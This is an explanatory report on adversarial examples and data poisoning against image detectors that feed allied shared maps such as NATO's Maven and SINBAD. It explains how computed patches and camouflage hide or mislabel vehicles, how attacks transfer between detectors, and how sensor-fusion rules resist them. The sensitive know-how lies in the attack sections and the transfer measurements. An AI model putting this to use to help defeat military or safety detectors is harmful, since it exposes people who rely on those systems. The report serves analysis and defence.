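# Adversarial examples in coalition situational understanding

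## How allies build a shared picture, and what an adversarial example is

Coalition situational understanding is what allied countries jointly know about a situation and what they expect to follow from it. They build it from data, models and human judgement spread across nations. For example, the satellite may belong to one country, the software that searches its images to a second, and the officer who acts on the result to a third. The officer usually works from a shared picture, a combined map or database of objects, positions and labels that several nations rely on.

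More and more of those labels come from machine learning. A classifier is a trained model that assigns a label to an input, such as "tank" to a photograph. A detector is a trained model that finds objects in an image and labels each one. Someone can make either kind of model give a wrong output by deliberately altering the input, sometimes only slightly. This weakness is well known, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Most of their work concerns one model and one image. In a coalition, partners pass the label on to people who never saw the image and may not know which model labeled it, so a wrong output can persist long after the model produces it.

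### One vehicle, from sensor to map

Take a missile launcher on a ten-metre truck, parked at the edge of a wood, while an imaging satellite under contract to country A passes overhead. (The example and its numbers are invented; the steps are ordinary ones.)

The camera turns the scene into a grid of brightness values. At half a metre per pixel, the launcher becomes a strip about twenty pixels long and six wide. Its height, engine heat and what it was doing a minute earlier are lost unless another sensor recorded them.

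Country A then runs a detector on the image. A typical detector scores many candidate regions against every label in its list, discards those that fall below a threshold, merges the ones that overlap, and outputs what remains. Each entry has a box (the pixel coordinates), a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the entry for the launcher is "missile launcher, 0.71". The runner-up label, "fuel tanker", is not passed on, and often the image isn't either, since a line of text takes much less bandwidth. The 0.71 equals the chance that the label is right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the launcher had scored just under the threshold, the output would have no entries, as it would for an empty field.

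The next step is fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or contributors into one estimate. Country B has a radar report of a large vehicle, twenty minutes older than country A's report and eighty metres from the position it gives. Software or an analyst has to decide whether both reports describe the same vehicle. If so, the two reports are merged into one entry with a single position and label, and the confidence normally goes up because two sources agree. Whether it should go up depends on how independent the sources were. If country B's analyst labelled the radar return after reading country A's report, the system has counted one observation twice. The merged entry rarely holds enough detail to show whether this happened.

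Finally, an officer from country C sees a red symbol on a map with a time beside it. The officer can trace the symbol back to the original image only if the software allows it and country A permits it. The officer would also need the provenance, which is the record of which sensor, model and nation produced the report. Provenance is easy to drop because it is stored in extra fields that nobody misses when things go well.

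A map can preserve more information than this. *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) describes a research display on which the user can switch each sensor's icon between its type (camera, microphone) and the flag of the country that owns it. Colours show the degree of belief that something important is happening: red for strong, amber for medium, yellow for weak and blue for not significant. The user can also open the original video and audio for a detected event, with highlights on the parts that contributed most to the detection. The researchers fed the display sensor recordings from live exercises but had not yet tested it on people. Because it was a laboratory tool, it is evidence of what a shared map could preserve, but not of what maps in field use do preserve.

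### Awareness and understanding

The standard account of what the officer should get from the map comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 set out three levels of situation awareness. The first is perception, such as seeing that there is a launcher at a particular spot. The second is comprehension, which means understanding what the elements mean together. For example, a launcher, two supply trucks and a freshly cleared patch of ground look like a firing position. The third is projection, which means anticipating what comes next, such as that the launcher could fire within the hour. Each level builds on the one below it, and a detector takes over part of perception.

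Armed forces use a related term, situational understanding. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) quotes UK doctrine, which defines it in two steps. Awareness plus analysis gives comprehension, and comprehension plus judgement gives understanding, which includes foresight. Endsley counts projection as part of awareness, but the military definitions place it under understanding, so "awareness" in a military paper may mean only a good estimate of the present.

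The coalition version of the idea owes most to DAIS ITA (Distributed Analytics and Information Science International Technology Alliance), a research programme that the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence have sponsored since 2016. Early in the programme, *Deep Learning for Situational Understanding* (Chakraborty, Preece and colleagues, 2017) described the problem as combining insight into the present with foresight about the future, when both the data and the computers that process it are scattered among partners who restrict what they share. The paper also argued that a person will often have to guide the process and interpret its output, and that this rules out models whose workings nobody can inspect.

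Preece and Cerutti set out the four-layer architecture that the programme settled on. At the bottom are the data sources, which are physical sensors and human reports. Above them, an information representation layer learns concepts from the incoming data and models the objects and their relationships; the detector that produced "missile launcher, 0.71" belongs here. An information fusion layer then estimates the current state of the world, which is the insight. The top layer, prediction and reasoning, uses that estimate to work out what may happen next, which is the foresight. Each layer passes its inferences up to the next. Information also flows down to adjust the models and can redirect the sensors. All four layers are spread across the coalition, so a British model may process American video, and a third country's software may reason about the result.

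### What a coalition changes

An officer who doubts a label from their own army can call the unit that produced it, but if the label came from an ally, rules may restrict that call. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI work in the team behind the main NATO system, explained in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that a nation sharing intelligence can attach conditions to its use. If it tags an image "not for targeting", the software can keep that image out of the targeting tools. This protects the nation that owns the data and probably makes nations more willing to share, but two users of the same system can then have different evidence about the same object. Restrictions can also apply to training data. An ally that cannot get real images of a rare launcher from its partners has to train on whatever data it has or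 buy a finished model.

Trust is also uneven. Staff learn over months how often their own country's detector is wrong about tankers, but they have no such experience with a model that a new partner brought last week. A score of 0.71 from one may go with a quite different error rate than 0.71 from the other. Barrett-Powell and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for their display, since people in hastily formed teams have to work out how far to trust a tool that another nation supplied.

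Allies may also use different labels. Suppose country A's detector distinguishes launchers from fuel tankers, while country B's has only "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle". Merging their outputs requires either discarding country A's detail or guessing at country B's. Preece and Cerutti ask for a minimum common language among people and programs that can also express uncertainty. NATO has common formats for some of this. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that the alliance's system complies with standards 4774 and 4778, which govern how to write a security marking and bind it to a piece of data. These standards are useful for provenance but don't define what counts as a launcher.

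### Systems now in use

The most prominent multinational system is NATO's Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines data from many separate databases on one map. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 for intelligence fusion, targeting, battlespace awareness and planning, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared to run on the alliance's classified network, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported more than 10,000 users that summer. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that all 32 member nations had access by the end of November, but that some middle-ranking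 staff still preferred to use PowerPoint slides.

The American version, at least, uses learned detectors. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington research institute, describe computer-vision models that find and label possible targets in live satellite and drone feeds. Each possible target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. The installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The American software also includes a tool that speeds up the release of intelligence to allies.

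Less is public about NATO's own version. The NCIA announcement mentions large language models, generative AI and "machine learning", but not image detectors. DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* noted at the time that NATO also warned against confusing its purchase with the Maven programme of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. That agency runs the image-recognition side of the American effort, from which the data-combining software grew in 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

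After an industry day in November 2025, NATO connected tools from French, German, Finnish and British firms. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) quotes a Palantir blog post from March about the industry day. CSIS describes a March 2026 Palantir post in which object detections from an outside AI system flow into Maven. This appears to be the same post. If so, NATO's system has taken in the output of outside detectors, at least in demonstrations. There seems to be no public information on which detectors feed the operational map or how often they are wrong.

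NATO has been clearer about a smaller system, SINBAD, an experimental service that its members fund jointly. SINBAD searches daily commercial satellite images for movements of troops, heavy equipment, aircraft and ships. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *SINBAD* (2026), it uses both optical cameras and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes collected along the sensor's path and can therefore work through cloud. AI tools detect changes and irregularities and alert staff in real time. The aim is that "all Allies have a common operating picture". The command presents SINBAD as an addition to what nations already collect. If it were every ally's only source, an error in it could mislead them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several sources fail for the same reason, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are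 right.

Shared suppliers could have a similar effect without any shared system. In November 2026, Adamowski reported in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery* (2026) that Germany and Poland had turned to the same Polish firm for software that analyses radar images. The firm may well train a separate model for each country, but an outsider would take a German and a Polish report for two independent opinions, and might be mistaken. Earlier in the year, according to AFCEA, France had tested its own command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise, as a response to Maven. That is awkward for anyone who wants one common platform, but it might also leave the alliance with fewer weaknesses in common.

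### What counts as an adversarial example

A model f assigns a label f(x) to an input x, whose correct label is y. An adversarial example is an input x′ that an attacker makes by altering x, using only the changes open to them, so that f(x′) ≠ y. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, the condition becomes f(x′) = t, which is usually harder to meet.

The changes open to an attacker depend on the setting. In much laboratory work, the attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small for a person comparing the two images to notice. The crew of a launcher in a wood cannot access the pixels in country A's computer, but they can change the scene with paint, netting or a printed sheet. An adversarial patch is a computed pattern, confined to one area of a scene or image, that is meant to make a model fail. It may be garish, and an analyst who looked at the picture would spot it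 immediately, so it works only if no analyst looks in time.

An attacker can try to make a detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or mislabel one that is. These attacks damage a shared picture in different ways. A false report of a launcher adds an entry that somebody can check, for instance by sending a drone, but the check takes time, and checking a hundred such entries would take a great deal of it. A mislabelled object also leaves an entry, but if a launcher is labelled as a fuel tanker, the entry looks unremarkable and nobody sends a drone to check it.

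When an adversarial example hides an object from the detector, the usual safeguard, a person who confirms each label, helps least, because that person reviews the boxes the detector drew and a hidden object has none. Analysts could in principle check the remaining images too, but there are too many. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

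These attacks are all forms of evasion, which alters the input to a trained model. Poisoning happens earlier and alters the data or updates from which a model learns. If an enemy slipped mislabelled pictures of launchers into a training collection, the resulting model would fail on ordinary images, without any paint or patch. Evasion requires some influence over the scene or the signal, while poisoning requires a way into the data supply. A coalition that pools its data has more of these entry points to guard.

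Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know its structure and learned parameters, so they can calculate which change will harm its performance most. In a black-box attack, they know at most its outputs. Keeping military models secret doesn't fully rule out white-box attacks, because models get stolen, commercial suppliers sell to more than one customer, and many detectors start from the same public designs.

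Adversarial examples resemble two older problems, jamming and decoys, but the differences affect what a defender should do. Jamming drowns a sensor's signal in noise, and the operator generally knows that something is wrong because the picture degrades. An adversarial example leaves the sensor working and the output looking normal. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, imitates a real object well enough to deceive people as well as machines, whereas an adversarial example exploits what one model or a family of models has learned and may not fool a human observer. The two can overlap, since someone could paint an adversarial pattern on an inflatable tank.

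Detectors make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. They miss vehicles in fog and mislabel types that were absent from their training data. Such inputs are called out of distribution because they differ from the training data, whether or not anyone intended them to. A wrong label looks the same on a map whatever caused it. Calling it an adversarial example requires evidence about the input and about someone's intention, and an officer in country C who sees only a symbol and a time has neither.

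### The argument that joined the two subjects

Tomsett, Widdicombe and colleagues (2018) brought together adversarial examples and coalition situational understanding in *Why the Failure?*. They worked within DAIS ITA, at IBM, University College London, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the US Army Research Laboratory. They began with two obstacles to using machine learning in a coalition. Commanders must be able to justify their decisions, so they need models whose outputs they can interpret, and many learned models are very sensitive to certain changes in their input. Tomsett and colleagues argue that these obstacles are linked, because understanding why a model fails under attack also gives insight into how it reaches its everyday answers.

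Such a failure matters to a coalition because each layer of the DAIS architecture takes its input from the one below, so an error in perception can pass upwards. Suppose a painted pattern makes the system classify the launcher as a fuel tanker. A tanker, two trucks and a cleared patch of ground look like a refuelling stop, which poses no threat within the hour. A reviewer would find no mistake in the reasoning, because each step after the first is sensible. The upper layers can also redirect the sensors, so the error could lead them to point a satellite in high demand at something else.

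It is less clear how far an error passes up through the layers. A second sensor may contradict the label, or an analyst may know that the enemy never refuels there. The layered design is a good reason to expect some errors to get through, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they will.

Sharing between allies creates new routes for attack and new means of defence. If five nations hold copies of one detector, an enemy can steal it from the nation that guards it worst and gain white-box knowledge of the model all five use. If an enemy tampers with one partner's data, it can also corrupt the models of every ally that trains on that data. But allies can help defend one another by contributing a different kind of sensor, at a different angle and with an independently built model, which a single army may lack. There is no obvious reason why a pattern that fools one camera's detector would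 also fool a foreign radar's. The balance between these risks and benefits therefore depends largely on whether the allies' models fail separately or together, which has to be measured.

In 2018, Tomsett and colleagues presented an argument, illustrated with examples from the literature and their own experiments. Preece, Braines and colleagues, working in the same programme, later addressed defence in *Coalition Situational Understanding Via Adaptive, Trusted and Resilient Distributed Artificial Intelligence Analytics* (2021). They combined neural networks with logical rules to recognise a coordinated attack on a city from sound and video. The system withstood targeted poisoning of its models, and they found that the mix of sensor types made it much harder to attack. However, resilience was a side topic for them, and the result comes from one scenario adapted from a NATO exercise.

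## Theory: why a small change can fool a classifier, and an ally's classifier too

Whether allies' models fail separately or together depends on why a single model fails, which is easiest to see in the simplest kind of classifier.

### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a weight learned in training. It adds up the products and a constant b to get a score:

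s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose a positive score means "missile launcher" and a negative one "fuel tanker". The formula 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns the score s into a confidence that the object is a launcher, so a score of 0 gives 50%.

Now let an attacker move every pixel by at most e. To get the label "fuel tanker", the attacker should darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative weights, each by the full e. Every pixel then lowers the score by e times the size of its weight, and the total shift is

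e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other change within the limit lowers the score further. For an image of 10,000 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.01, changing each pixel by e = 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. A score of +1 (73% confidence that the image shows a launcher) becomes −1 (27%), although no pixel has changed much.

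Random noise of the same size does far less harm. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size the typical shift is only about 0.02. A classifier can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail on a computed change no larger than the noise.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) set out this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The perturbation raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger e of 0.25, but people can still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white.

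The shift grows with the number of pixels the attacker controls, and the launcher crew from the previous section controls only about 120. With weights of 0.01, they would have to move each of those pixels by 0.83, nearly the whole range from black to white, to bring a score of +1 down to 0. A real model probably puts more weight on the vehicle than on the trees, so a smaller change might be enough. Still, the need for large changes when an attacker controls few pixels helps explain why adversarial patches tend to be garish.

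### Finding the change in a deep network

A deep network passes the image through many layers and has no single list of weights to read off. A white-box attacker uses the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when the model gives the correct label little confidence. Its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss, and how fast.

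Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe most attacks as attempts at one optimisation problem: among all changes δ in an allowed set S, find the one that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. The one-step method, which comes from Goodfellow's paper, moves every pixel by e in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + e × sign(gradient)

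This gives the exact answer for the linear classifier above and an approximate one for a deep network. The repeated-step method takes smaller steps, recalculating the gradient and pulling back any pixel that has gone past the limit after each one. It usually finds a more damaging change because the gradient of a deep network varies with the input.

To test whether an attacker could do much better, Mądry and colleagues restarted the repeated-step search 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that attackers who rely on gradients won't find a much more damaging change, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

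A black-box attacker doesn't have access to the model's gradient. An attacker who can send images to the model and see its outputs can search for an adversarial example by trial and error. An enemy who never sees an allied detector's output has to build the example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the detector.

Anyone who alters the scene instead of the image file faces a further difficulty. Angle, distance, light and camera noise all change the pattern before it reaches the model, and a change computed for one exact image often stops working. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) therefore sampled random viewpoints, lighting and noise, and searched for the surface pattern that gave a chosen wrong label the highest average log-probability across them, with a penalty for visible difference. They 3D-printed a turtle with such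 a pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball, designed to be mistaken for an espresso, as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

Athalye and colleagues found that averaging over a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. A crew that doesn't know when or from what angle the satellite will pass therefore probably needs a more conspicuous pattern than a crew that does.

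### Why such inputs exist

Researchers agree on how to find adversarial examples in deep networks, but not on why there are so many. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed local linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. As a result, many small changes to the input add up much as they do in the linear sum. The main evidence was that the one-step method works. On handwritten digits, it made one deep network wrong 89% of the time, with an average confidence of 98% in its mistakes. A strongly nonlinear model, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, was wrong 55% of the time, but its average confidence in those mistakes was about 1%.

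*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the theory's assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on a single linear piece of the network, and found many pieces between them. The one-step direction also tended to cross more pieces than a random direction did. These results rule out the strict version of the theory, but a looser version can survive, because a line made of many short straight pieces can still rise steadily.

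Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They call any number computed from an image a feature, and write the two possible labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is clearly positive, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. They claim that ordinary images contain many features that are useful but not robustly useful. Models learn these features because training rewards only accuracy.

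Their best evidence comes from an experiment on small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly until a trained model gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. But a new model trained only on this collection correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. When they gave each class its own fixed wrong label, so that the visible content consistently indicated the wrong answer, the new model still labelled 43.7% correctly. The alterations must have carried information that also helps to classify unaltered photographs.

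Researchers disagree about how to describe fragile features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, and so are less alien than they sound. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose representations from them alone.

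A third explanation is too little data. A training set can be large enough for a model to label ordinary images correctly but too small to determine where the boundary between classes lies in the gaps between those images. In simple mathematical models, learning to resist attack can take far more examples than learning to be accurate. This matters to armed forces, which may have only a few dozen images of a rare launcher. But a lack of data can't be the full explanation. If adversarial examples resulted only from chance patterns in one sample, models trained on different samples should fail on different inputs, but they often fail on the same ones. A model trained on such patterns also wouldn't do well on new photographs, but the one in the mislabelling experiment did. Ilyas and colleagues allow that other causes may operate alongside fragile features.

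Recent work supports the view that adversarial examples exploit a mixture of shared features and blind spots in individual models. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked one model and then tested the results on four copies that differed only in their random starting values. If the copies' outputs also changed, the attack had used features that all the models had learned. If they hardly changed, it had found a blind spot in one model, which the paper calls a bug. Bugs became less common as the allowed change grew. When each pixel could move by one brightness step, 64% of the successful examples left the copies almost unaffected, compared with 40% at three steps and 0.2% at eight.

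The two kinds also differ in how well they survive changes to the image. Crawford's team made a set of examples designed not to fool the copies, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them. About 86% went back to their correct label, whereas 95% of the examples from an ordinary attack kept the wrong one. A pattern painted on a truck has to be large and work from different views, so it probably relies on the shared kind of weakness and could fool an ally's classifier too. This evidence is limited, though, because the experiment used tiny photographs and near-identical models.

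### Why an attack on one ally's model can work on another's

If the weakness lies in the data, two developers working independently can both build it into their models. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the mislabelled photographs. The original model's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these photographs, as one would expect if transfer comes from learning the same fragile features.

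In an older experiment, Goodfellow's team trained twelve networks on the same digits from different random starts and averaged their outputs. An attack computed against all twelve made the averaged output wrong 91.1% of the time. An attack computed against just one of them still made it wrong 87.9% of the time, so the other eleven offered almost no protection.

Allies can end up with such near-copies in several ways, most obviously by sharing a base model. To build a detector, developers usually start from a backbone, a ready-made network that turns an image into features, and adapt it to their own labels. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that altered images transferred between models with the same or closely related backbones, even when one model drew boxes around objects and another traced their outlines. But the damage differed from model to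 model, so two allies with the same backbone might see different errors.

A shared dataset has a similar effect. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, cite an earlier experiment in which Staff and others trained detectors on separate and overlapping sets of images. The more the training data overlapped, the better the attacks transferred. Allies who pool scarce images of a launcher should each get a more accurate detector, but their detectors may also share more weaknesses.

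Classifiers from the same supplier may have much in common, including their training methods. An enemy who buys, steals or imitates one of them can take time to prepare an attack and expect it to work fairly well on the others. If the models are unrelated, the enemy would need a single pattern that fools all of them. Such patterns exist, but they are harder to make and would require a reasonable stand-in for every model.

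Transfer can also depend on factors less related to procurement, such as detector size and training method. In Bayer and Münch's tests, patches computed on large detectors generally transferred better than those computed on small ones. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, can make a target harder to fool. In Goodfellow's digit tests, examples made on an ordinary network fooled an adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

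### Measured transfer between detectors

Most of the recent measurements test how well patches hide people from YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors. Bayer and Münch's 2024 study was the broadest and covered 280 patches and 28 detectors. Patches made on the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best, while those made on RT-DETR, the only non-YOLO design, transferred poorly.

Two later works report success rates, the share of objects that the attack hid. *SwitchPatch* (2025) tested patches on two YOLO versions and on EfficientDet, which has a different design. In *AdvSerial* (2026), Huang, Ren and colleagues put computed patterns on the clothing of simulated pedestrians and tested them on YOLO models and on D-DETR. D-DETR is built on the transformer, the type of network used in large language models.

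| Source | Pattern made on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SwitchPatch* | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 50% |
| *SwitchPatch* | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | 47% |
| *SwitchPatch* | YOLOv3 | EfficientDet | 26% |
| *SwitchPatch* | YOLOv5 | EfficientDet | 31% |
| Huang and colleagues | YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues | YOLO models | D-DETR | 16–62% |
| Huang and colleagues | D-DETR | YOLO models | 74–75% |

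The *SwitchPatch* figures come from the first of three attack scenarios. In the second, the rates were only about 20% within the YOLO family and 10% outside it.

In *SwitchPatch*, patterns transferred best between detectors of the same family, and the *AdvSerial* results mostly agree. Transfer also depended on direction. Patterns made for YOLO transferred poorly to D-DETR, but those made for D-DETR worked in about three-quarters of attempts against YOLO. An ally that buys an unusual detector may therefore gain some protection from attacks designed for its partners' models without giving its partners any protection from attacks designed for its own.

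The evidence on Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, is contradictory. In one part of *AdvSerial*, patterns made on YOLO models succeed against it 4% to 30% of the time. In another, a pattern made on YOLOv2 succeeds 79% of the time, and the paper describes no difference between the tests that would explain the gap. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) found that patches made on YOLO worked well on Faster R-CNN, but patches made on Faster R-CNN did not work well on YOLO. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports good transfer in both directions. On balance, it would be unwise to rely on the lower figures from *AdvSerial*.

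Updating a detector may also defeat a pattern made for an older one, at least until the attacker updates the pattern too. Huang's team tested seven earlier patterns, all made for YOLOv2, on YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. Against six of them, the newer detectors still found at least 92% of the people. The seventh, AdvReal, cut the share to 83% on YOLOv8 and 86% on YOLOv10. The team's own pattern, also made on YOLOv2, cut it further, to 64% and 67%, but YOLOv12 still found about 92% of the people with either of these two patterns.

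*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) is the closest of these studies to a military setting. Researchers from the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB presented it at a military communications conference. They used one YOLOv10 model to compute splinter-style camouflage and digitally dressed rendered people in it, but nobody had yet printed the patterns on cloth. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Across YOLO versions 9 to 12, it was 0.37 lower on average than with random camouflage in the same colours, with mean drops ranging from 0.18 for the most resistant model to 0.51 for the least.

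That comparison with random camouflage matters because covering part of an object already makes it harder to detect. *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, 2023) reports success rates of up to 75% on retrained models and 78% on other architectures. But on one model, random patches alone reduced average precision from 0.66 to 0.40, while the computed patches reduced it to 0.11.

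Detectors that combine several sensors can also be fooled. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a 3D object computed to fool a camera detector and a multi-sensor fusion detector at the same time. When the researchers replaced the camera detector with one of a different design, the object still fooled both detectors 54% of the time. When they replaced the fusion detector instead, it fooled both 66% of the time. They never replaced both at once, so each test included one detector the object had been designed to fool.

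These numbers apply more to allies who share training data than to allies who don't. Many of the detectors, including all of those in the Bayer, Huang and Fraunhofer camouflage studies, were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Transfer could be much lower between detectors that two nations trained on their own imagery. An alliance would most like to rely on that case, but public studies have barely tested it.

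### What a certificate proves

A robustness certificate proves that no adversarial example exists for one input and one set of changes, which a failed search for one can't prove. In the linear classifier example, the weights have a total size of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so a change of at most e per pixel can't shift the score by more than 100 × e. If an image scores +3, no change below 0.03 per pixel can alter its label, whatever method the attacker uses. For an image that scores +1, the certificate covers only changes below 0.01 per pixel.

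For a deep network, the defender has to calculate the equivalent of the 100, a ceiling on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. The true ceiling is hard to compute, and safe estimates tend to be much too high, so the certificate covers smaller changes than the network could withstand.

More important for a coalition, the proof holds only for changes that someone specified beforehand. In Mądry and colleagues' method, the defender must first define what the attacker may do, because a guarantee means nothing without that definition. Suppose the crew ignores the limit of 0.03 per pixel and hangs up a printed sheet that covers 400 pixels, 4% of the image. If the sheet can change each of those pixels by 0.8, the score can drop by 400 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 3.2, and the image that scored +3 gets the wrong label. The certificate is still correct, but it doesn't cover changes larger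 than 0.03 per pixel.

A certificate does not show that the label is correct. A model that mistakes a launcher for a tanker can have a certificate for "tanker", and so can a model trained on poisoned data. One nation's certificate is also no evidence about an ally's model. If a certified label enters a shared picture, the certificate's limits would have to be shared with it, or officers may take the certificate as a general guarantee of quality.

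### Must robustness cost accuracy?

The explanation from fragile features suggests that making a model robust must, at least sometimes, lower its accuracy on ordinary images, because the model can no longer use some of the features that help it label them. Ilyas and colleagues prove this for a simple artificial problem with two overlapping clouds of points, where training for robustness keeps the model from learning the most accurate classifier. Measurements on real images often agree. In Crawford and colleagues' tests on small photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%. The attack could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps.

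Yet Ilyas's paper also gives a very similar artificial problem in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and robust training finds it while ordinary training does not. People also label most of these altered photographs without trouble, which is an informal argument that the photographs contain the information a robust classifier needs. The loss of accuracy may therefore come from current training methods, or from networks that are too small. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label ordinary images. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow's adversarial training even cut the error rate on ordinary images from 0.94% to 0.84%.

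For detectors, adversarial training may reduce accuracy only slightly, but it may also give little protection. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLOv10 model against patches, computed new patches against the result, and repeated the cycle up to five times. Average precision on unaltered images fell only from 0.59 to 0.58. The trained detectors resisted the first patches better than the original had, but newly computed patches still reduced their performance and also transferred better to other YOLO models. A nation that hardens its own detector this way could therefore push an attacker towards patches that work better against its allies' detectors.

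## Theory: what happens when several reports are combined

A shared picture rarely relies on one sensor. Extra sensors can protect it because an enemy may have to fool several at once, but how much they help depends on the rule that combines their reports and on whether the sensors fail for separate reasons.

### Three sensors and three rules

Suppose three sensors watch the edge of the wood. Each misses a launcher 10% of the time and raises a false alarm over empty ground 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The fusion software could put a launcher on the map when any one sensor reports it, when at least two do, or only when all three do.

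If one report is enough to put a launcher on the map, the map misses a launcher only when all three sensors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But a false report from any one sensor then creates a false entry, so empty ground is marked as a launcher 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time. If all three reports are required, the two error rates swap. If two are required, the map is wrong when exactly two sensors err (2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), so both error rates are 2.8%.

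Now let an attacker control one sensor's output, either by breaking into it or by fooling its classifier.

| Rule | Misses, no attack | False alarms, no attack | Attacker hides a launcher | Attacker conjures a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one report | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 19% | 19% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

The rule that best resists hiding does not resist conjuring at all, and vice versa. The two-of-three rule is a compromise. The attacker succeeds against it whenever at least one of the two honest sensors errs, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. That is much better than relying on the attacker's sensor alone. Relying on one honest sensor would be better still, since it errs only 10% of the time, but the officer doesn't know which sensors are honest.

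A coalition can use different rules for different decisions. It could send a drone to look whenever any one sensor reports a launcher, but require reports from all three before a strike. But the first rule would produce about 271 false entries over 1,000 empty clearings.

### When the sensors share a weakness

All of these figures assume independent errors. Suppose an officer thinks it equally likely that a launcher is or isn't in the wood, and none of the three sensors raises an alarm. The chance that a launcher is there after all is

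0.1³ / (0.1³ + 0.9³) = 0.001 / 0.730 = 0.14%.

Now suppose that 5% of launchers carry a pattern that fools all three models. Three misses then have a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, and the chance that a launcher is there becomes

0.051 / (0.051 + 0.729) = 6.5%.

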